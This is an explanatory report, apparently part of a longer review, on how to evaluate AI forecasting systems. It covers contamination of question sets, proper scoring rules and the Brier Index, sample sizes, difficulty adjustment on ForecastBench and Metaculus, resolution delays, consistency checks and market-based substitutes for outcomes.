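A question drawn from today's news can still have an old answer. When Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in June 2022, RealTime QA included a quiz question about the year the browser first appeared. Kasai and colleagues estimate that 10% to 12% of RealTime QA's questions needed no recent information. Pęzik and colleagues had to discard many such questions, and kept only 1,713 of the 8,415 that their program drafted.

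Daily Oracle's filter is meant to remove such questions, but some got through. One was how many US states would lie in the path of the April 2024 total solar eclipse, which astronomers had calculated long before.

A question whose answer can change may still have the same answer after a model's release. FreshQA is a fixed set of 600 questions, some with answers that change over time. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro answered 74% of them correctly, compared with 20.5% on LiveNewsBench. Even on the questions that FreshQA classes as fast-changing, it answered 47% correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the answers change slowly and predictably, so a model with old information is often still right.

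New questions also tend to resemble old ones. Dai and colleagues found that a word's frequency in Daily Oracle's questions over the previous 100 days closely predicted whether it would appear the next day. A model trained on a year of questions about interest rates or a presidential campaign will have seen questions like many of the next day's, and may guess well from what usually happens.

The same problem affects Uncheatable Eval, which scores predictions of newly published text. In September 2026 Tan and colleagues reported results for 80 base models on 7,000 texts collected in July, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. Each fragment of text counts as −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so a fragment given a probability of 50% counts as one bit and one given a probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as about ten. The score is the total number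 of bits as a percentage of the text's original size, and lower is better.

Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 6.0%, with 3.2% on C++ code and 9.2% on English fiction. Code is highly repetitive, so even a file written yesterday is mostly predictable. In a report on the Yellowstone flood, the word "Park" after "Yellowstone National" would add almost nothing to the score, while the number of people evacuated might add ten bits or more. A model can therefore score well while missing most of the new facts.

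*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended, to make sure that the fact itself is new. A program looks for entries that changed after a model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023. It excludes cases where the new answer matches the old one, for example because a player has returned to his previous club. It then writes a question and supplies a Wikipedia article that contains the new answer.

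In the multiple-choice version, the options are the new answer, the old answer, an unrelated answer and "Unknown". Choosing the old answer shows that the model relied on its memory even though the prompt included the correct answer. As the facts became more recent, Mistral-Nemo-12B chose the correct answer less often (down from 91% to 85.5%) and the outdated one more often (up from 6% to 13%).

Wu and colleagues call their questions strictly free of contamination, but this depends on the models' stated cutoffs. A fact can also be public before it takes effect. Messi announced his move in June 2023, weeks before he joined the club, so training data that runs to the end of that month could contain the answer. For such facts, testers should compare the model's release date with the announcement date.

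## Scoring forecasts and comparing one release with the next

A tester can mark an answer about a past flood right or wrong, but a 70% forecast of a flood is compatible with either outcome. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testers therefore average scores over many forecasts, and their choice of scoring rule affects which forecasters do best.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

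The Brier score of a forecast *f* is (*f* − *o*)², where the outcome *o* is 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is *p*, the score averages (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect the best score by saying 70%. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

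The logarithmic score has the same property. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and any other scores below 0. Its average is *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), which is highest when *f* equals *p*.

Plain accuracy counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. The table shows how five forecasts would score on average for an event with a true chance of 70%. It also includes the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

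| Forecast | Accuracy | Absolute error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.496 | 0.246 | −0.685 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.460 | 0.220 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.420 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.340 | 0.250 | −0.765 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.304 | 0.294 | −1.389 |

If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, accuracy gives the same score whether they report 70% or 99%, and absolute error gives a better expected score for reporting 99%. Paleka and colleagues note that several forecasting papers report accuracy, but they would use it only as a sanity check.

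The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on near-certain forecasts. A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of −4.6. Raising the forecast to 99.99% hardly changes the Brier score but doubles the logarithmic penalty to −9.2, and at 100% the penalty is infinite. One wrongly recorded outcome can therefore dominate an average logarithmic score.

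Paleka and colleagues calculate how errors in recording outcomes reward cautious forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the resolver records 2% of outcomes incorrectly. A forecaster who knows every true probability would then get a better logarithmic score by never forecasting below about 4% or above about 96%. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* keeps its submissions between 2% and 98%, and Metaculus reports that most winners of its bot tournaments set similar limits.

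### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to interpret because their units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore introduced the Brier Index, now ForecastBench's main scale:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On an index that converts Brier scores to percentages, perfect foresight scores 100%, always answering 50% scores 50%, and being certain of the wrong outcome every time scores 0%. When the index was introduced, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' score of 0.103 became 67.9%. The index is not the percentage of correct answers. Someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side every time but score only 51%.

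Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but corrected the post in March 2026 after readers pointed out that it isn't. For a single question, the index equals 100% minus the absolute error, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts. This distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions that each have a true chance of 70%, the forecast that maximises the index is very close to 70%. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores of hundreds of questions and then converts the average to the index, which keeps the same ranking as the average Brier score. Converting each question's score before averaging would rank forecasters by absolute error.

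Converting Brier scores to the index changes the shape of a trend. Early in 2026, a straight line through the record Brier scores implied that AI would match superforecasters in March 2027, while a straight line through the same records on the index implied May 2027.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose events have a true chance of 70%, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. When an event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the first model does better by 0.07. When it doesn't, the errors are 0.49 and 0.36, so the first model does worse by 0.13. The better forecaster therefore loses on three questions in ten, on average. Its average lead is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.092, roughly nine times the average.

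Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this variation by √*n*. A 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.092 / √*n* on either side of the average lead, and this distance falls below 0.01 at about 320 questions. Even then, the observed lead would be below its true value about half the time by chance, and the interval would include zero. For an 80% chance of excluding zero, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80, and the tester needs about 660 questions. If the worse model's forecast had been 65% instead of 60%, both question counts would be four times as large, about 1,300 and 2,600.

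Successive releases may differ by less than this. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the best models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, two releases three months apart would differ by 0.004. If the lead varied as much as in the example, showing this difference with 80% reliability would take about 4,100 questions. Comparing models that mostly agree would take fewer, but an ordinary Metaculus season, with about 300 questions, would usually be too small.

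### When the better forecaster looks worse

Average scores can also mislead when a test mixes uncertain events with rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of Yes and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who always gives these base rates scores 0.25 on the uncertain questions and 0.0475 on the rare ones. One who predicted every rare event perfectly but gave 50% on the rest would average 0.125. One who gave the base rate on the rare events but scored 0.15 on the uncertain ones would average about 0.10 and rank higher. If the rare events were earthquakes or wars, many people would prefer the forecaster who predicted them, despite the worse score.

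A model can also look skilled just by matching its forecasts to how often questions resolve as No. In the Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus resolved 67% of the yes-or-no questions as No. Answering 33% to all of them would have scored 0.221, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast that uses only the overall share of events that happened.

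Another common measure is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to show how this measure can penalise a useful forecast. Forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. One who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five 10% forecasts comes true, a rate of 20%, and none of the 0.5% forecasts does, so the better-informed forecaster looks worse calibrated.

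The proper scores rank the two forecasts correctly. The uniform forecast has an average Brier score of 0.0099, and the better-informed one has 0.0085. But all 100 questions depend on a single election, so they provide little more evidence than one question would.

### Linked outcomes and gambling

Questions in other tests are similarly linked, since one recession or one war can settle dozens of them. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the difference between two models' scores has a correlation of *r* within each group, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many questions. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the number needed rises from 660 to about 2,000.

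Metaculus gives lower weights to some bot questions whose outcomes may be linked. In spring 2026, the top ten bots would have been the same without the weights, except that the eighth and tenth would have swapped places. ForecastBench can ask for forecasts on the same question for several dates, so counting every resolved forecast as independent would overstate the amount of evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 400 questions produced 791 outcomes. For some of its comparisons, the paper estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their dates, which keeps linked outcomes together.

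Links between questions also let a forecaster reach the top of a table by gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting many political events of 2025 before the 2024 US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a gambler bases every answer on the assumption that one of them will win.

In one worked example, a hidden fair coin decides whether all later coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The honest forecast for each toss is a 50% chance of heads, which has a logarithmic score of −0.69. Always forecasting a two-thirds chance of heads scores an average of −0.64 per toss if the hidden coin favoured heads and −0.87 if it didn't. Across both cases the average is about −0.75, which is worse than the honest score. But if one forecaster always gives heads a two-thirds chance and another always gives tails a two-thirds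 chance, one of them will almost certainly finish ahead of the honest forecaster after enough tosses. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said afterwards that they had structured their answers to maximise their chance of winning.

It is unclear whether language models consistently gamble this way. A table with dozens of models will still tend to exaggerate the skill of the leader, which may simply have favored the correct outcome of one large event. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and varying the dates of both the forecasts and the outcomes. Splitting the 2025 questions by month would not help if all the forecasts were made before the election.

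Overconfidence can improve a forecaster's score on a short test even when the questions are independent. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a forecaster's own account of tournament results, points out that counting someone's best finishes rewards overconfidence. Suppose five independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, and an honest forecaster says 10% for each while an overconfident one says 2%. There is a 59% chance that none of them will happen, in which case the overconfident forecaster scores better.

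### Different questions for different releases

Many questions used to test an older model have expired by the time its successor comes out. A tester who gives each model questions from its own period can't compare their raw scores, because the difference may come from the questions. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, had seven models answer 40 questions from Manifold after reading a briefing on each. The choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores, and the choice of model for 0.5%. On two other sets of 40 questions, the models' share was 3.2% and 7.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate that share well, and a panel with weaker models would have shown larger differences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* attributes 62% of the variation on ForecastBench to the questions.

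*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3. This is better than a human crowd's 0.149 in one earlier paper and worse than a score of 0.121 in another, but the three scores come from different sets of questions. Sampling error alone gives o3's score an interval of about 0.116 to 0.154, which includes both of the other scores.

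Two models can also end up with different questions in the same test if one of them leaves some unanswered. In early experiments for *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, keeping a running summary of the evidence greatly improved the scores of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the model submitted forecasts for 82.4% of the market questions with the summary and only 6.2% without it, and the software entered 50% for each missing forecast. The paper leaves out these results because much of the improvement came from submitting more forecasts.

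When a system skipped a market question, ForecastBench originally used the crowd's forecast instead. Most systems do worse than the crowd, so skipping these questions could have improved their scores. According to *ForecastBench*, the rule may seem too generous, but it kept systems from gaining an advantage by copying forecasts from the market websites. The top models answered every question, so the rule didn't affect them. The current leaderboard requires a model to answer 95% of the questions and assigns a forecast of 50% to the rest.

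### Running older models again

The most direct remedy is to give the older model the new questions too. The tester can then subtract one model's score from the other's on each question, which mostly cancels out the question's difficulty. In the 70% and 60% example, 660 shared questions were enough for a reliable comparison. With separate questions for each model, the comparison would take about 3,300 questions per model, even if every event had the same 70% chance.

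*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* shows how much the gap between two systems can depend on which questions each one answered. The paper's system had a Brier Index of 73.3 over two rounds of ForecastBench, while xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5 but had entered only the first round. On the questions both had answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8 and was not statistically significant.

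Metaculus runs older and newer models side by side every season. In spring 2026 it ran 65 bots of its own with almost the same prompt it had used since 2024, changed mainly to support new types of question. Keeping the prompt nearly fixed matters because, by Metaculus's estimate, good software around a model can help as much as about nine months of model progress. There were fewer models than bots, since eleven of the bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements, and the differences in their results could have been chance.

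Metaculus compares forecasters with logarithmic scores. The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(*a*/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster's peer score is the average of its head-to-head scores against all the others. If three bots gave the outcome 80%, 60% and 40%, their peer scores would be about 49, 6 and −55. Peer scores add up to zero, and a hard question doesn't lower a bot's score if the others did equally badly on it. Metaculus normally averages peer scores over the time a question is open, but for bots it uses a spot peer score, which counts only the forecast at closing.

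The table shows average spot peer scores for five of the Metaculus bots, measured only against the rest of its own panel.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| GPT-5.1, standard effort | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

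GPT-5.2 came out about eight months after o3 but did hardly any better. Reasoning effort had a clearer effect. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 250 tries. However, the eight comparisons used the same questions, so they weren't fully independent.

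Peer scores are comparable only within one field of competitors. If stronger bots enter, an unchanged bot's score will fall. The best of Metaculus's simple single-prompt bots placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, largely because outside developers built better software. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores because a bot that answers only a few questions may get a high average by luck. One bot had an average good enough for the top five but placed 41st because it answered only 51 questions.

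Rerunning the older model also requires the vendor to keep offering it, and its knowledge will be more out of date than the newer model's. The comparison is fair when the tester wants to know which model to use today, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether the newer model reasons better.

### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench uses a statistical correction that can compare models with no questions in common. It estimates the difficulty of each question, subtracts that from the forecaster's Brier score, and adds back the average difficulty of all questions:

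adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For market questions on the tournament board, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose a spring model scores 0.14 on questions where the market scored 0.12, and an autumn model scores 0.11 where the market scored 0.08. The autumn model has the better raw score, but it trails the market by 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the spring model. Adding an average difficulty of 0.077 to these gaps gives adjusted scores of 0.097 for the spring model and 0.107 for the autumn model. ForecastBench averages the adjusted scores before converting them to the Brier Index.

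Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the models' scores. It treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and chance. If several models answer two rounds of questions and all score 0.03 worse on the second, the method attributes the 0.03 to harder questions. This works only if enough forecasters take part in both rounds and their ability doesn't change from one round to the next. A model's knowledge becomes outdated even though its weights don't change, and ForecastBench drops models from the difficulty estimates a year after their training cutoff.

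The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. In the results, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

The adjustment assumes that when a question is harder for the market, it is harder for every forecaster by the same amount. Dominus checked this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that when the market's error rose by 0.01, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.007. The adjustment therefore favours whoever answered the harder questions. In the example above, the spring questions were harder by 0.04, which would give a typical forecaster an undeserved advantage of about 0.013, more than the spring model's lead of 0.01.

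Item response theory (IRT), an older statistical approach from exam analysis, allows for more differences between questions. *An IRT forecasting model* uses it to estimate each forecaster's expertise, along with each event's difficulty and how sharply the event separates good forecasters from poor ones (its discrimination).

An adjusted Brier Index can also change when nobody has made a new forecast. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made all their forecasts in July 2024. On the 57 market questions resolved so far, their Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100, and this lead of 0.017 had stayed essentially the same. The index fell because the average difficulty of the whole collection had risen by 37%, and ForecastBench adds that average back before calculating the index. A new release with the same lead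 would also have scored 75.6 in August, and would have looked 4.7 points worse than the superforecasters if compared with their April figure. Dominus recommends quoting the lead over the market instead. The leaderboard file also switched from Brier scores to the index in March 2026 without changing its column names, so a series that spans that date contains a false jump.

The method is least reliable for comparing new models with superforecasters. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, already had no questions in common with them. On dataset questions, the two can be compared only through a chain of other models, starting with those that took part in 2024, and each link adds error. On market questions, both are compared with the market. A lead of 0.017 over the 2024 markets is equivalent to the same lead over the 2026 markets only if the markets were equally accurate in both years. If they have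 improved, for example because good AI systems now trade on them, the adjustment undervalues today's models.

Dominus found that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of market questions raises their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The correction can't show whether the markets have changed since 2024.

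## How long the outcomes take to arrive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. If a forecasting test takes longer than that, many users will have replaced the model before the results arrive.

ForecastBench runs a round every two weeks, and the first one after 9 June fell on 21 June. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its first round, so one built on Claude Fable 5 could have appeared there on 10 August, only 22 days before the next release. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, took a little longer. It entered the round of 31 August, and the Forecasting Research Institute scheduled it for the leaderboard on 20 October, 74 days after its release.

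Metaculus runs a faster contest, MiniBench, alongside its main bot tournament. It scheduled MiniBench rounds for 4 and 18 May, with most questions opening in the first few days (Metaculus, 2026). The main tournament's summer questions run from 18 May to early September.

| Test | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, preliminary leaderboard | About 10 days, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved |
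| Metaculus MiniBench | A new round every two weeks |
| ForecastBench, main leaderboard | 50 days |
| Metaculus main bot tournament | About four months |
| ForecastBench, longest questions | Ten years |

In the original *ForecastBench* design, forecasters answer each dataset question at up to eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. Only the 7-day and 30-day horizons fit between the two Claude releases. Market questions can also stay open for years. One from September 2025 is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024, Dominus counted only 57 that had resolved by August 2026.

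### What an early score leaves out

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and some commentators said AI had caught up. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had fallen below them. Good Judgment attributes the March result to noise in a small sample.

The minimum of 225 questions is too few to establish a small lead. In the earlier example, two models forecast 70% and 60% for events with a true chance of 70%. After 225 independent questions, the 95% interval extends 0.012 on either side of an average lead of 0.01, so it includes zero. Linked outcomes make the interval wider.

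The announcement was premature, but what it described soon happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers these early rankings fairly robust. According to Dominus's summary of its analysis of market questions, about 70% of the systems in the top quarter are still there after 50 days. The main leaderboard can therefore change a good deal after a system joins it.

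Forecasting is usually easier close to the event, so adding more questions won't correct an early score if they all have short horizons. Chi and colleagues gave three models only the evidence available by a chosen date, and the models' accuracy rose from about 62–65% in the first third of a question's forecast window to 77–80% on the day before the question resolved.

A ranking can also depend on how long the outcomes take to arrive. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compared two sets of research software running Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, the company's own and the vendor's. The two did equally well on questions 30 days ahead. At 60 days, the Brier score with the vendor's software worsened to 0.154, while the score with FutureSearch's stayed between 0.143 and 0.145. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was one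 of several comparisons, and the company was testing its own product.

Another bias affects questions about whether something, such as a strike or a resignation, will happen by a deadline. Such a question can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline has passed. Suppose a tester asks about 100 events that each have a 30% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly over time. After three months about nine have happened, and every resolved question is a Yes. A model that forecast 30% for everything has a Brier score of 0.49 on those nine, while one that forecast 90% has 0.01. At the end of the year, their scores across all 100 questions will average 0.21 and 0.57, so the model that forecast 30% will have the better score.

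Questions such as whether a minister will stay in office until December have the opposite bias, because they can resolve early only as No. ForecastBench's dataset questions largely avoid the problem, since a program compares figures for fixed dates. For other questions, the tester can use deadlines to choose which ones to score. A score published after three months would then include every question due by that date and leave out a one-year question, even if the event has already happened.

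### The market price as a provisional answer

Withheld solutions avoid the wait, and a backtest can cut it to hours. FutureSearch uses a backtest of 1,907 questions to develop its forecaster but still treats live tournaments as the source of truth. Researchers have looked for ways to score live forecasts before the outcomes are known.

Until a market question resolves, *ForecastBench* scores a system's forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's prediction market price or crowd forecast. This works because prices tend to move towards the eventual outcome as the event approaches. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus calculates a Brier score of 0.0767 for the price on the day forecasts were due and 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier.

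Including open questions also reduces the bias towards early Yes answers. In the example of 100 events, an accurate market would give each of the 91 that haven't happened after three months a chance of about 23%. Scored against that 23%, the forecast of 30% gets about 0.005 and the forecast of 90% gets about 0.45, so the better forecaster is already ahead.

These provisional scores are too low to compare with final ones because they leave out the part of the Brier score that comes from the randomness of the outcome. The 30% forecast that scores 0.005 today will score about 0.18 on average once the outcome is known. When two systems have answered different questions, the one with more open questions will therefore look better than it is.

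The market price is a poor standard when the market is wrong. Suppose an event's true chance is 10% but the market gives it 30%. One model forecasts 10% and another copies the market. Measured by squared error against the price, the copier scores a perfect 0 and the better model scores 0.04 until the price moves. Against real outcomes, the better model would average 0.09 and the copier 0.13. Close agreement with the market is common on ForecastBench. For one of the top 30 entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, though Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove the system copied.

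Checking a model's answer against a later market price may expose a convincing but mistaken argument months before the outcome arrives, if the argument persuaded mainly the raters. The check misses the mistake if traders believe the argument too, but they have a reason to avoid this because they can lose money, and the price may correct before the question resolves.

### Consistency between related forecasts

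A tester can find some errors without any information about the world by checking whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model gives each party in a two-party election a 60% chance of winning, at least one forecast is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned ten consistency rules into an automated test. A program takes a forecasting question, writes logically related ones and puts each to the model separately.

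To measure how badly the answers conflict, the test treats them as betting odds and calculates the profit that someone could make from them whatever happened. For an event given probability *p* and its opposite given *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

If *p* and *q* add up to 1, the profit is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of 0.057, because an error of a few points matters more near 0% or 100%.

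Researchers tested eight models as forecasters, most of them in several configurations, on two sets of questions whose outcomes they already knew. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. Across all ten consistency rules, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the question set and the measure of inconsistency. Error rates on the general-knowledge test MMLU were a weaker guide to Brier scores, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 on the same two sets. But part of the relationship between consistency and Brier scores reflects that stronger models do better at both, and the sample of forecasters was small.

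The individual rules differed widely in how closely their violations tracked Brier scores. The best was the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. A model breaks this rule if it gives an interest-rate cut a 60% chance, a rise in share prices after a cut 50%, and both together 45%, because the last figure should be 30%. Measured by guaranteed profit, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news reports. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

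One reason may be that some rules are easier than others for a model to satisfy without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional rule, a longer version of it, and a rule about the chance that at least one of two events happens. These three rules had the strongest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they agree with each other. Its answers became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. A developer who trained a model to pass these checks could therefore raise its consistency score without making its forecasts more accurate.

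Consistency checks are most useful for finding faults in forecasts that nobody can score for years. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of these checks, built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Passing is weak evidence that any single answer is right. Claude's forecast of a 72% chance of a Nigerian university strike would have passed if the model had also given a 28% chance of no strike. Persuasive accounts of the future are usually coherent, so a persuasive wrong answer can pass a consistency check more easily than it can pass any other substitute for an outcome.

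### Scoring against other forecasters

It takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, and the original Good Judgment Project needed nine months to build such a track record. A faster method scores people on how well they predict the forecasts of others who already have good records.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If the other group is careful and unbiased, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

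But people can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all arrive at 500 million by careful modelling. In each case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, the others can win only by doing it too.

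In a June 2021 experiment, 1,284 people predicted end-of-month figures such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching the predictions of a panel of superforecasters, and a third through a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, their typical scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The first two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and both were significantly better than the third's. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching did slightly but significantly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

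The result shows that expecting to be compared with experts can motivate people as well as expecting to be compared with the truth. It doesn't show that experts' answers are a good substitute for outcomes ten years away, since every question resolved within four weeks. The method also discourages people from using information that few others have. Someone who has read an important report that the other group has probably missed will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend using large teams, so that somebody on the other side is likely to have found the same report, and keeping each team's membership secret, so that friends can't coordinate their answers.

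A tester could score an AI model the same way, by its distance from a panel's median forecast. Suppose a panel had put the probability of the Nigerian strike at 30%, as FutureSearch's stronger system did. Claude forecast 72%, so the squared distance would have been 0.18, and the tester would have had a clear warning before the union signed its agreement. If the panel had first read Claude's rationale and moved to 65%, the squared distance would have been only 0.005. The panel should therefore forecast without seeing the model's answer, though this won't help if the panel and the model relied on the same misleading statements. A model that is better than the panel will also lose points wherever the two disagree.

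### Markets that settle without an outcome

An ordinary prediction market pays its traders once the outcome is known. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market that pays traders based on the last forecast instead of the outcome.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each one, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If that is 2%, for example, it will receive 50 forecasts on average. When it closes, the organiser pays a flat fee to the last few forecasters and pays everyone else according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

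*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The final forecaster has seen all previous forecasts and has information of their own, so their answer should be the best available substitute for the truth.

Paying the last few forecasters a flat fee protects against bluffing. Suppose forecasts start at 50%, and the first forecaster has weak evidence that the right figure is 49%. If the next forecaster knows almost nothing and will provide the final answer, the first can earn more by claiming 99%, because the second will take this for strong evidence and also answer about 99%. When payment depends only on agreement with the second forecaster, the first earns −0.693 by answering honestly and −0.055 by bluffing. With enough informed forecasters between the two, their evidence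 outweighs the bluff, and the first earns the most by answering honestly.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove this under strong assumptions. Everyone must reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs, and each must have their own piece of evidence that is independent of the others' once the outcome is given. A persuasive article that everybody has read breaks the last assumption. Copies of similar AI models would probably break it too, because the agents that ranked laboratory experiments agreed more with one another than with the measurements. Forecasters could then accept the same wrong answer one after another, and it could become the official result.

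Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test whether the design works in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) expresses doubt that an ordinary market could work if it paid out at its own final price, since nothing outside the market would give its contracts a value. The paper describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The market's predictions turned out to be 75% correct, but the traders had believed real outcomes would decide their payments, so the result isn't evidence for settling markets without real outcomes.

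### A timetable for one release

A persuasive wrong answer can pass all of these substitutes, so they work best as early warnings, with the score based on outcomes. The timetable below assumes the next model comes out after twelve weeks, and the tester can adjust the dates.

| Days after release | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Before release | Writes the questions, counting only events from day 10 onwards |
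| 0 to 3 | Runs the new model and its predecessor on every question and locks their answers and rationales |
| 4 to 9 | Collects raters' approvals and a panel's independent forecasts, and runs consistency checks |
| 10 to 50 | Resolves questions as they fall due and corrects faulty resolutions, but publishes no ranking |
| 60 | Publishes a first score for all questions due by day 50 |
| About 84 | Starts again with the next model, and gives the older one the new questions too |
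| 180 | Adds the questions due since the first score |
| 365 | Publishes the final score, with separate results for each horizon |

Raters must finish by day 9 because an approval counts only if they gave it before anyone could know the outcome. The first score comes ten days after the last deadline, which allows time for late official figures and for a person to check doubtful resolutions. The tester needs at least 660 questions due by day 50 to detect a difference as large as the one between the 70% and 60% forecasters.

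A small difference between two models may never become clear. On about 1,900 questions in FutureSearch's backtest, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 at a high effort setting and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005. The final score is still worth waiting for because it covers forecasts six months and a year ahead, where an early ranking may not hold. Questions with later deadlines can stay in the locked file without delaying the final score.

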